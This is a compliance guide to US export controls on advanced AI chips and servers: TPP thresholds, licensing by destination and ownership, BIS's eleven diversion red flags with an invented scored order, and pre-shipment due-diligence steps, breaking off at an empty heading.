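# Red flags for the diversion of advanced AI chips and model weights to restricted end users

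## What diversion is and what the export rules ask of sellers

The United States restricts who may obtain the most powerful AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these restrictions under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Diversion occurs when a controlled item is delivered to or used by someone other than the declared end user, or in a place other than the declared one, without the required license. If a data center in Thailand buys a server and ships it to Shenzhen without a license, that is diversion. It is also diversion if the server stays in Thailand but passes to a company that needed a license to receive it and had none.

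The rules are meant to keep the chips from restricted end users, which are parties that may not receive them without a license. These include parties on a US restricted-party list, military-intelligence users and restricted companies. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself operates.

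BIS learns of a sale in advance only when someone applies for a license. For other sales, it relies on server makers, distributors, data centers and cloud providers to notice suspicious customers or orders. A red flag is a fact about a customer or transaction that suggests a violation, and the seller must resolve it before going ahead with the sale.

### One server, from design to use

A server with eight Nvidia chips passes through several companies before it reaches the buyer. Nvidia designs the chips in California. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the silicon, and a packaging firm joins it to memory and tests the result. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then builds the chips into a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The largest buyers order directly from the server maker. Smaller ones often go through a distributor or reseller, who may have bought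 from another reseller, and a freight forwarder carries the crates.

At the end of the supply chain, a data center operator installs the server and either uses it or rents it out. Renting out computing power without handing over the machines is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The renter may have customers of its own, so the person who runs a job on the server can be four or five contracts away from Nvidia.

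| Stage | Who holds the item | How it can leave the declared path |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Foundry, packaging firm | The company that ordered the chips is a front for a restricted company |
| Sale | Server maker, distributor, reseller | The buyer on the order is not the real buyer |
| Transit | Freight forwarder | The crates travel on from the declared address to another country |
| Operation | Data center | The operator sells or moves the machines after installing them |
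| Rental | Data center, cloud provider | The machines stay where they are and a restricted company uses their computing power |

Under the EAR, a shipment out of the United States is an export, a shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and a change of end use or end user within one country is an in-country transfer. The license requirements for AI chips apply to all three, even for a server that never enters the United States, because the foreign direct product rule brings certain foreign-made goods under the EAR when US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. BIS has kept the worldwide version of that rule for advanced chips (National Law Review, 2026), and a foreign-made chip under the EAR stays under it after a factory builds the chip into a board or server.

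A customer in Beijing who rents chips remotely receives no goods, and for years BIS treated such rentals as a service outside its rules. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, now requires a license when the chips will supply a large volume of remote computing to restricted companies.

### Which chips the rules cover

The EAR identify goods by numbered entries on a control list. Entry 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and assemblies that contain them. Many servers fall under another entry, such as the one for encryption equipment, and a seller who checked only that entry could miss the chips inside. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added paragraphs marked ".z" to nine entries to identify products that contain a controlled chip. The "advanced AI chips" of the export rules are the chips and servers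 under 3A090, 4A090 and the ".z" paragraphs.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add the result to a third) that the chip can in theory perform per second, in trillions. Chip makers count each step as two operations, so their advertised speeds already include the formula's factor of 2. The formula's result is therefore the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length.

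Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, about 989 trillion operations per second, so multiplying by 16 gives the same TPP. The formula includes the bit length so that a designer gains nothing by quoting the speed in a coarser number format. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

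Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 also lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. The EAR use the "dense" figure, which counts no skipped operations, so anyone who uses the larger figure will calculate a TPP that is double the correct value.

The 2023 revision set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also covered if its performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough, which keeps designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips.

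Other export rules also use TPP. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026), BIS reviews license applications for China case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 and its successor, the H200, fall under both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not because its TPP is roughly 36,000. The remote-access control uses "aggregate TPP", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as the total TPP of all the chips and listed equipment in a group. The threshold is 12 million, equivalent to 758 H100s or about 95 eight-chip servers.

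### Where the item goes

A seller needs a license to export advanced AI chips to certain countries. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the ones that matter for AI chips are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargo, including China). The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country. The 2022 controls mainly covered China and Macau. In 2023 BIS extended them to every country in these groups except those that also belong to the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) gives the totals as 24 countries from D:1 and D:4 and 22 from D:5. Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Qatar were among the additions. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors* (2023), BIS expanded the controls because it had seen Chinese entities use third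 countries to divert or access restricted items.

A seller's chance of getting a license depends largely on the destination. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS currently presumes denial for Macau and D:5 countries and approval for D:1 and D:4 countries. The exception is weaker chips for China, which it reviews case by case. A Saudi data center can therefore expect its license unless something in the application worries BIS. The requirement is there so that BIS can review the sale before the chips ship.

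Before the November 2026 rule, a distributor could ship H100 servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a BIS license, as long as nothing else about the customer required one. The rule introduced a license requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS reviews these license applications case by case, considering factors such as how well the country's export controls work and whether its government cooperates on enforcement.

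No license is necessary in the five countries if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments every month. According to the National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, the control-list paragraph, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian operator there has to apply. This exclusion covers only the destination-based requirement. WilmerHale notes that the separate control on remote computing has no exception for data centers that American companies run.

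In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from country group D:4 to A:5. This would ordinarily have removed the license requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists them as Emirati government agencies, eight American companies (including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Oracle) with their subsidiaries, and the Emirati firms G42 and Core42. G42 and Core42's approval ends on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. The exemption applies only if every end user in the transaction is on the list. Everyone else in the Emirates still needs a license, which BIS will presumptively grant.

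### Whose company receives it

A seller can also need a license because of who owns the buyer. Under the headquarters test, in force since November 17, 2023, selling an H100 to a subsidiary of a Beijing company requires a license whether the subsidiary is in Frankfurt or Beijing, so checking the delivery address is not enough.

For about a year there was some doubt about whether the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide that incorporated part of the test. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and some exporters asked whether the headquarters test had ended too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, answered that the test predates the Diffusion Rule and still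 applies to all destinations outside the United States. Until further notice, the guidance lets bona fide data center operators keep using the chips they already had. On June 17 BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the answer about the headquarters test also covers servers and other products under the ".z" paragraphs.

The regulation covers items "for an entity" with its headquarters in one of these places, and the meaning of "for" is disputed. BIS reads it broadly in the preamble to the November 2026 rule. According to the passage quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a shipment is "for" a restricted company if that company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or if it remotely uses more than half of the data center's computing power. BIS maintains that this was always the meaning and advises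 companies that acted on a narrower reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past data center deals "significant but contestable". That objection has merit, since BIS had long told cloud providers that computing services were outside the EAR. The dispute matters less for future sales, because sellers now know that BIS rejects the narrower reading.

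"Headquartered" is a loose term. When BIS introduced the test in 2023, it asked the public how to define the term. If a company has its registered office in Singapore but its founders, engineers and bank are in Hangzhou, a seller cannot tell from a mailing address where the company is headquartered.

### What a seller has to know

Some of these requirements carry strict liability, meaning they apply regardless of what the seller knew. BIS can impose a civil penalty on an exporter who ships a server to Vietnam without a required license, even if the exporter honestly believed that no license was necessary. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, published in 2026 before that November's rule, Hogan Lovells warned that BIS could enforce the headquarters test on the same basis. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale now place the test in a section of the EAR whose prohibitions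 generally depend on knowledge, so the strict reading may no longer hold, but it would be risky for a seller to rely on that.

Other prohibitions apply only to a seller with knowledge. These include the control on remote computing and the EAR's general ban on going ahead with a transaction when a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Under the EAR, "knowledge" covers awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

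Under BIS's general "Know Your Customer" guidance, in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR, a firm must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach it in the normal course of business. For example, it must not instruct its salespeople to discourage customers from talking about the end use or the final destination. Such a policy does not protect the company, and BIS will usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

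The same annex sets out the duty that a red flag creates. A seller who sees no red flags may ordinarily rely on what the customer says and need not investigate. Once a red flag appears, the seller has to inquire before shipping. The sale can proceed if the answer explains the red flag. Otherwise, the seller must either refrain from the sale or give BIS all the information and apply for a license.

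The November 2026 rule goes further for foreign data centers. The exporter now has to obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, even if nothing looks suspicious. The National Law Review and A&O Shearman describe a data center's refusal or inability to answer as a red flag that the exporter must resolve, while Holland & Knight and WilmerHale say it creates a presumption that the exporter knows of the prohibited use. In practice, under either reading, the exporter has to stop until it has an answer.

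Many of the red flags discussed later come from guidance, which is not law. BIS guidance issued on May 13, 2025 lists eleven red flags and seven due diligence actions for AI chips. BIS cannot penalize a company merely for skipping one of those actions, but the guidance still creates an indirect legal risk. Suppose a reseller's file shows a customer that matches a listed red flag, the reseller's compliance officer had read the list, and the reseller shipped without asking any questions. An investigator would then have good evidence of conscious disregard, which is enough to establish knowledge. The guidance creates no new offense, but it makes a seller's claim that it didn't understand the signs very hard to believe.

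The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties. A person who willfully violates the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil maximum per violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed amount, which the statute set at $300,000 and Commerce adjusts for inflation. The January 2025 adjustment raised the fixed amount to $374,474. For AI servers, the relevant limit is twice the transaction's value, or $60 million on a $30 million order. BIS can also revoke licenses and bar a company from US exports, which a distributor of American hardware may fear more than the fine.

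### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

Recent texts use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older ones use "artificial intelligence". Only the term has changed, so an "SI semiconductor" is the same chip as before. According to a footnote in the November 2026 rule, the change comes from Executive Order 14434.

- **October 7, 2022.** BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips, directed chiefly at China and Macau.
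- **November 17, 2023.** The revised controls take effect, with the headquarters test, the wider country groups and five new red flags.
- **December 2024.** BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) refines the controls on advanced computing and chipmaking items.
- **January 2025.** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, including a control on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model). A day later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds procedures for foundries and packaging firms.
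- **May 13, 2025.** BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule and issues the May 2025 guidance.
- **September 30, 2025.** BIS extends its restricted-party lists to companies that listed parties own by half or more. It then suspends this "affiliates rule" from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Sellers need to confirm whether BIS has renewed the suspension.
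- **January 2026.** BIS moves the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. The conditions in the Federal Register include sufficient supply for American customers and independent testing in the United States.
- **May 31, 2026.** BIS reaffirms the headquarters test.
- **July 2026.** BIS changes the status of the United Arab Emirates.
- **November 19, 2026.** The November 2026 rule takes effect, four days after BIS (2026) announced it in a press release that credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule brings remote access under control, adds the five countries, and repeals the Diffusion Rule together with its control on model weights. It is an interim final rule, already binding but open to public comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still amend it.

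## The warning signs in an order for AI chips

A seller who notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping, so sellers need to know which facts count as red flags. The main list for AI chips is in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025). BIS wrote its eleven flags in response to diversion schemes it had found and calls the list "non-exhaustive". The flags add to the general ones in Supplement No. 3, which apply to all kinds of goods.

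Much of the list was already familiar to exporters. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), the flags about residential addresses, mail centers and virtual offices echo BIS's earlier guidance on chips reaching Russia and Iran. BIS tailored other flags to AI chips, including those about how an order compares with the customer's purchases before 2022 and whether a data center could run the machines.

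### The buyer's purchasing history

Flag 1 applies to a customer that received no advanced AI chips, or products containing them, before October 2022, when BIS first restricted them. Flag 2 applies to a customer that received some before then but has received significantly more since.

Until October 2022, a company in Shenzhen could order these chips openly. After that, anyone who wanted to supply it illegally needed a buyer somewhere else. That buyer could be a new company set up for the purpose, with no earlier purchases, or an established trader whose orders suddenly grew.

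Most honest buyers also raise flag 1 or flag 2. Few chips on sale before October 2022 were powerful enough to count. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. Many of the companies that now buy AI servers had no use for them before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A cloud company founded in 2024 and a hospital that bought its first AI server last year both raise flag 1. The large cloud companies do have a purchasing history, but they have bought so many chips since 2022 that they raise flag 2. A customer avoids both flags only if it bought chips before October 2022 and has not bought many more since, and few large buyers have done that.

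A seller's records show only its own sales, so it has to ask the customer about purchases from competitors. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that companies will need to monitor their transaction flows to track this warning sign, which is a burden for a distributor whose branches keep separate customer files. BIS does not say how large an increase is "significant".

The date of incorporation is easier to find, and BIS recommends checking whether it falls after October 2022. The date is more informative when considered with the size of the order. If a company is three months old, has no known investors and wants to spend $50 million, the seller has good reason to ask where the money comes from.

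### The buyer's premises and public face

Flags 3, 4, 6 and 8 concern shell companies, which exist on paper to order goods and pass them to someone else.

Flag 3 applies when a customer gives a residential address, names no other place where the chips will be used, and orders more than a private person could need. It applies to someone who orders twenty servers to a flat, but not to a hobbyist who has one card delivered there. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the twenty servers are clearly going to run somewhere else. A startup registered at its founder's home can remove the flag by naming the data center where it rents space, so few honest companies should have lasting trouble with it.

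Flag 8 covers a reported end user whose address is really a law office, a virtual office or a shipping and receiving company, and so is not, in BIS's phrase, "a unique storefront for that organization". A front company needs a legal address but has no staff or machines to house. Many young software companies don't need an office either, because their employees work from home and their servers are in someone else's building. Some ordinary companies also use the address of the firm that handles their corporate filings. The seller can look up how many other companies share the address and then ask where the engineers work. A call with the people who will run the servers also helps, because a front company can rent an address much more easily than it can produce someone who knows how the machines will be networked.

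Flag 6 is about the consignee, the party named to receive the goods. BIS lists banks, mail centers, freight forwarders, logistics companies and retailers outside electronics as parties that do not usually need large quantities of AI chips. If one of them appears as the ultimate consignee, the real recipient may be missing from the paperwork. It may also appear there for an innocent reason. A bank may be financing the purchase or leasing the servers to the customer, and large banks also run their own AI models. A forwarder belongs in the documents as an intermediate consignee and may be listed as the ultimate consignee by mistake. The seller should therefore find out what the party does in the transaction before treating its line of business as suspicious.

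Flag 4 combines two signs of unequal value. The first, little or no online presence, is true of many shell companies, but also of investment funds that avoid publicity, family firms and startups that have not announced themselves yet. The second is differences between the English and non-English versions of a company's website "that raise red flags". The wording is circular, but the idea is sound. If a Singapore cloud company's English pages describe an independent regional business while its Chinese pages give a head office in Hangzhou, the difference bears directly on whether the sale needs a license, whereas an outdated translation that omits two products does not. Software can translate the pages, but someone has to read both versions and decide whether the difference matters.

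In the same document, BIS mentions a few smaller mismatches, such as a phone number from a different country than the customer's supposed location. It also warns that a customer's unwillingness to attest to the requested information may be a red flag.

### The buyer's connections

A company on a restricted-party list can try to buy through a sister company or under a new name. Flag 7 therefore applies when a customer's address is the same as a listed party's or similar to it. The seller checks the address against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the restricted-party lists of several US departments.

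Two companies that share a suite and a telephone number are probably connected. Sharing only a building is weaker evidence, and honest tenants of large office buildings and business parks will regularly trigger this flag, especially if the screening software ignores suite numbers. Addresses transliterated from Chinese or Arabic cause both missed matches and false ones, because one building's address can be spelled several ways and different buildings can have nearly identical spellings.

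Flag 5 applies when the seller cannot determine where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, or when the customer refuses to say or gives an incomplete answer. This flag matters more than most of the others because, under the headquarters test, a seller who does not know the parent cannot know whether the sale needs a license.

Private owners sometimes have legitimate reasons for discretion. An investment fund, for example, may have promised its investors confidentiality. A company whose founders moved from China to Singapore may also be unsure where its "headquarters" is, because BIS uses the word loosely. But such a company can usually explain its situation. Unlike a flat refusal, an answer such as "our founders and half of our staff are in Hangzhou, here is the shareholder register" gives the seller information to assess, even if it leads to a license application.

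### The destination

The first part of flag 5 covers a different gap, where the seller does not know the servers' final delivery or installation address. A diverter may leave the address blank because it would reveal the scheme. A distributor that buys for stock may leave it blank because it has no end customer yet, and a cloud company may order servers months before it has chosen a data center. BIS suggests that customers state whether they will use the items, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A distributor can then explain the missing address, though the seller still needs to know what will happen when the distributor sells the stock.

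Flag 9 applies when the purchaser's address is in a country for which AI chips already require a license. It is an unusual red flag because having an office in Riyadh or Hanoi is not deceptive. It helps most when the purchaser and the delivery are in different countries. If a company in Hanoi buys servers for a site in Tokyo, the seller should ask whether the servers will stay in Tokyo.

A license for the transaction resolves the red flag, and many honest buyers will be able to get one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for certain chips, so some buyers in China may now be able to get one too. The seller still needs the license before it ships.

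### The use of the machines

Flag 10 applies when the data center named in the order does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers. If the site could never run them, they are probably meant for another site. The flag also applies to some honest operators, because a data center under construction may be waiting for its grid connection, and an older one may need new cooling before it can house AI servers.

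Read literally, flag 10 no longer applies once the operator signs a statement, even a false one. BIS therefore recommends that suppliers visit the site or have an independent certified auditor confirm the statement. As part of its checks before shipment, the seller can also compare the site's electricity supply with the power the ordered chips would draw.

A government can require this kind of information, which a seller can only request. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A regulator with both figures could notice a site that has imported thousands of chips but uses too little electricity to run them. BIS's guidance leaves that comparison to the seller, before delivery and with whatever documents the customer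 is willing to share. The Malaysian approach also has the advantage of covering machines already installed.

Flag 11 applies when a buyer rents out computing power and does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. The suspicion is that a restricted company will use the servers remotely, though they may never move. A cloud company that accepts anyone with a credit card may be unable to affirm where its users are headquartered because it never asked who owns them. One that sells through resellers may know only the reseller. If a provider says it has Chinese customers, the seller has to find out how much computing power they use and for what.

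### The older, general flags

Several of the general red flags that BIS has published for decades fit AI servers well. One, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* (1996), is a customer that declines routine installation, training or maintenance. An AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and is difficult to set up, so most buyers want the manufacturer's help and warranty. A buyer that refuses both may not want a technician to see where the machine is. The largest cloud companies also do without this help, but they can easily show that they have their own engineers.

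The same text covers an abnormal shipping route, packaging that does not suit the shipment or destination, vague delivery dates and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. If servers built in Taiwan for a customer in Germany will pass through Hong Kong, the seller should ask why. Sometimes the forwarder simply consolidates its cargo there. Last-minute changes deserve particular attention because the seller may have already finished checking the original route.

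Another general red flag is a customer that does not know what the product can do but wants it anyway. A company that runs AI servers will have opinions about memory, networking and cooling, while an agent buying for someone else may know only a model number and a quantity. A small firm buying its first server can be equally vague about the hardware, but it should be able to say what problem it wants to solve.

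Supplement No. 3 also warns of products that do not fit the buyer's line of business, such as several sophisticated lasers ordered by a small bakery. For AI chips, the equivalent might be a furniture importer that orders fifty servers. This warning overlaps with flag 6 but applies to the purchaser and the end user as well as the consignee. Companies do change their line of business, and some of today's AI cloud providers began as cryptocurrency miners, so the seller should check for staff and premises that match the new business.

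Another listed red flag is a customer willing to pay cash for a very expensive product that buyers would normally finance. This has become a poor indicator in the AI market, because suppliers may ask for large deposits or full payment in advance when chips are scarce, and a startup that has just raised money may prefer to pay at once. It is more useful to check who is paying, since money from an unrelated company in a third country needs an explanation regardless of when it arrives.

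The annex has grown since 1996. BIS added five flags in 2023, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* counts eight more in the December 2024 rule. Many of the later flags concern chip manufacturing and matter mainly to foundries and equipment makers.

### Whether the list still applies

The November 2026 rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, but the May 2025 list was a separate document. In its summary of the November rule, BIS describes rescinding the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule and does not mention the list. Morrison Foerster likewise describes the repeal as removing license exceptions and the control on model weights. It is therefore sensible to treat all eleven flags as current. A seller should still check BIS's website for a replacement, especially since the November rule also amends Part 732 of the EAR, which contains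 Supplement No. 3.

Two of the flags apply more widely than their wording suggests. One is Flag 9, which refers to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and excludes members of A:5, so its wording leaves out the United Arab Emirates and the five countries added in November 2026. But according to its own explanation, the flag covers destinations that require a license, so it now applies to all six countries, subject to their exemptions. Screening software that checks only country groups would miss them.

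The change to flag 11 is larger. The flag mentions only users headquartered in China, while the new rule covers Macau and every D:5 country. The data center must also check direct and indirect ownership or control. Holland & Knight says the rule extends to a customer outside these countries that trains models for a company inside them. Under the rule, a data center's failure to answer questions about a cloud provider's users is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" (quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026) unless the seller resolves it first. BIS has not attached that legal consequence to a flag such as a thin website.

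The guidance also recommends extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. But the H100 servers needed to reach the new control's threshold draw only about 1 megawatt in total, so a seller who scrutinizes only sites above 10 megawatts would overlook many that are large enough to need a license.

### Weak signs and strong ones

BIS does not weight or score the eleven flags, or set a number at which a seller must stop. Its guidance for banks comes closer to a ranking. BIS (2024) recommended that financial institutions "heavily weigh" a customer's presence on one of its restricted-party lists. It also identified four flags that may be enough to establish knowledge, including a refusal to give details about end users or ownership.

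The strength ratings in the following table are therefore judgments and have no official standing. Each rating depends on how many honest buyers share the trait and how directly the trait bears on the license requirement.

| Flag | What software can check | What a person has to decide | Strength on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No purchases before October 2022 | Sales records, incorporation date | Whether the company's business explains the order | Very weak |
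| 2. Sharp rise since then | Sales records | Whether the growth is plausible | Very weak |
| 3. Residential address | Type of address, quantity | Whether a private person could use the chips | Strong |
| 4. Thin or inconsistent website | Age of the site, translation | Whether the differences matter | Weak if thin, strong if the versions contradict each other on ownership |
| 5. Unknown installation address, headquarters or parent | Missing answers on a form | Whether a partial answer is enough | Strong |
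| 6. Unlikely consignee | Registered line of business | What the party does in the transaction | Moderate |
| 7. Address shared with a listed party | Address matching | Whether the two companies are connected | Strong for the same office, weak for the same building |
| 8. Virtual or shared office | Number of companies at the address | Whether the company operates elsewhere | Weak |
| 9. Purchaser in a licensed country | Country of the address | Whether a license covers the sale | Decisive for licensing, weak as a sign of deceit |
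| 10. No confirmation of power, cooling or space | Missing statement | Whether the evidence is convincing | Strong |
| 11. No confirmation about cloud users | Missing statement | Whether the provider's own checks are good enough | Strong, especially since November 2026 |

Screening software works best on addresses, dates and blank fields. It can settle flags 1 and 2 most completely, but these are also the least informative. For the stronger flags, software can save a seller time by finding the initial sign, but people who understand data centers still have to judge whether the explanation is believable.

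A seller has to resolve even a weak flag, so a low score is not permission to ship. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warns that BIS could treat a failure to update internal policies for the new list as an aggravating factor. Because flags 1 and 2 apply to so many customers, the practical approach is to put the relevant questions on every order form. A score can then help the seller decide which answers to examine most closely.

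### An invented order with four flags

Suppose a server maker receives an order from Tejo Norte Compute, a fictional cloud company in Lisbon founded in February 2025. It wants 64 servers with eight H200 chips each, at a total price of about $20 million, for a rented hall outside the city. Portugal is not among the countries for which AI chips require a license. The seller's checks turn up four facts:

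- The company has no purchases from before October 2022 (flag 1).
- The address it gives for itself as end user is a virtual office that 200 other companies use (flag 8).
- Its only shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The customer calls the owner "a private investor" and declines to say more (flag 5).
- The operator of the hall confirms the lease but says it has reserved only 150 kilowatts for this tenant. The servers would need about 650 (flag 10).

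Simply counting these warning signs would be a mistake because some are stronger evidence of diversion than others. If one order in 200 of this kind is a diversion, each new fact changes those odds according to how much more common it is among diverters than among honest buyers. The ratios here are made up for illustration.

| Fact | How many times more common among diverters | Chance of diversion afterwards |
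|---|---|---|
| Before any flags | | 0.5% |
| No early purchases | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| Virtual office | 2 | 1.6% |
| Undisclosed owner | 10 | 14% |
| Too little power | 10 | 62% |

The first two flags barely change the estimate. They also overlap, because a company founded in 2025 has no purchases from 2021 and is more likely than an older one to use a virtual office. Virtual offices might be three times as common among diverters as among other buyers, but part of that difference arises because diverters tend to be younger companies, and the seller has already counted age. The table therefore uses a ratio of only 2. A screening program that adds a full point for each flag would count the company's age twice.

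The undisclosed owner raises the new possibility that a restricted company controls the buyer. Being new does not explain why the buyer has not named its owner, since even a new company knows who owns it. The power shortage suggests that most of the servers will not run at the location given in the order. That evidence comes from the hall's operator, who may have no reason to protect the customer. Together, the two facts fit a recognizable scheme in which a hidden owner buys servers through Lisbon for use elsewhere.

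The answers to a seller's questions can quickly change the assessment. If the owner is a Danish pension fund and the operator produces a contract for another 600 kilowatts, the only remaining warning signs are that the company is young and uses a virtual office, both of which are common in the industry. If the owner is a company in Hangzhou, the sale needs a license under the headquarters test, even if the hall has plenty of power and every server would have stayed in Lisbon.

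## Checking a buyer before shipment

Many red flags come to light only if the seller asks for the facts behind them. In its May 2025 guidance BIS recommends seven due diligence actions for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, a group made up mostly of US allies:

1. Check the customer's date of incorporation, and in particular whether it falls after October 2022.
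2. Check whether any owner or ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
3. Check the end user and end use, including whether the customer's line of business fits the order.
4. Tell the customer, before doing business, that the goods are subject to the EAR and need a license for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.
5. Obtain an end-user certification that names every party and describes the intended use.
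6. Obtain a written attestation from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers.
7. Find out whether the data center could run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers.

The fourth and fifth actions cover American customers as well as foreign ones. A sale from California to Texas is not an export, but the buyer in Texas may ship the servers abroad the next week.

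The seven actions leave out some necessary steps, such as classifying the goods and keeping records, and BIS does not say in which order to take them. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. A seller can classify the item, screen the names, trace the owners, compare the company with its order, collect the signed statements, check the site, decide whether to ship, and file the records. The rest of this section follows that order, using an invented example in which a cloud company asks a distributor for 2,000 H100 chips, built into 250 eight-chip servers, for a rented hall.

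### Classifying the goods and screening the names

The seller gets the chip's control-list entry, including the specific paragraph, from the manufacturer and checks it against the chip's TPP. The order's total TPP also matters. At about 15,800 each, 2,000 H100s come to roughly 31.7 million, 2.6 times the threshold for the control on remote computing. The cloud company could exceed that threshold by renting about 95 of its 250 servers to restricted companies, so the distributor knows from the start that it must ask who the cloud company's customers are.

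The seller then looks up every party on the Consolidated Screening List, including the customer, the end user, each consignee, the freight forwarder, the data center operator and whoever is paying, and adds owners and directors as it learns their names. It should search for Chinese, Arabic or Russian names in both the original script and transliteration. When a name nearly matches, a registration number or date of birth will usually show whether it is the same party.

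A search with no match shows only that the US government had not listed that name on the day of the search. Months can pass between an order for AI servers and their delivery, so the seller should search again just before shipment.

### Tracing the owner

BIS suggests asking where the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents are headquartered. To check the answers, the seller starts with the company register in the customer's country, which in many places lists the direct shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the seller looks that company up too, and continues until it reaches a person, a government or a company with widely held shares.

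The search can also end in a jurisdiction whose company registers are closed to the public, such as the British Virgin Islands. The seller then depends on what the customer supplies. A shareholder register certified by the company's registered agent is better evidence than a chart the customer drew, and audited accounts that name the parent are better still.

American companies can be just as hard to trace. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, ended beneficial-ownership reporting for US companies in August 2026. The reports had gone into a register that was open to investigators but never to exporters.

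The seller needs the ownership chart for three separate legal tests, and a buyer can pass one and fail another:

- **The headquarters test** depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- **The November 2026 rule** requires chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, according to BIS. A Chinese investor with 20 percent of the shares and most of the board seats is relevant here even if the company's headquarters are in Singapore.
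- **The Affiliates Rule**, which BIS has suspended, depends on how much of the buyer belongs to parties on certain restricted-party lists, wherever those parties are.

Incorporation dates and business lines are easier to check. For new customers, BIS recommends asking for a copy of the business license, which normally gives both. The seller compares them with the order and the company's accounts. A newly founded cloud company may well want 2,000 H100s, but it should be able to name the investors or lenders paying for them.

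### The Affiliates Rule

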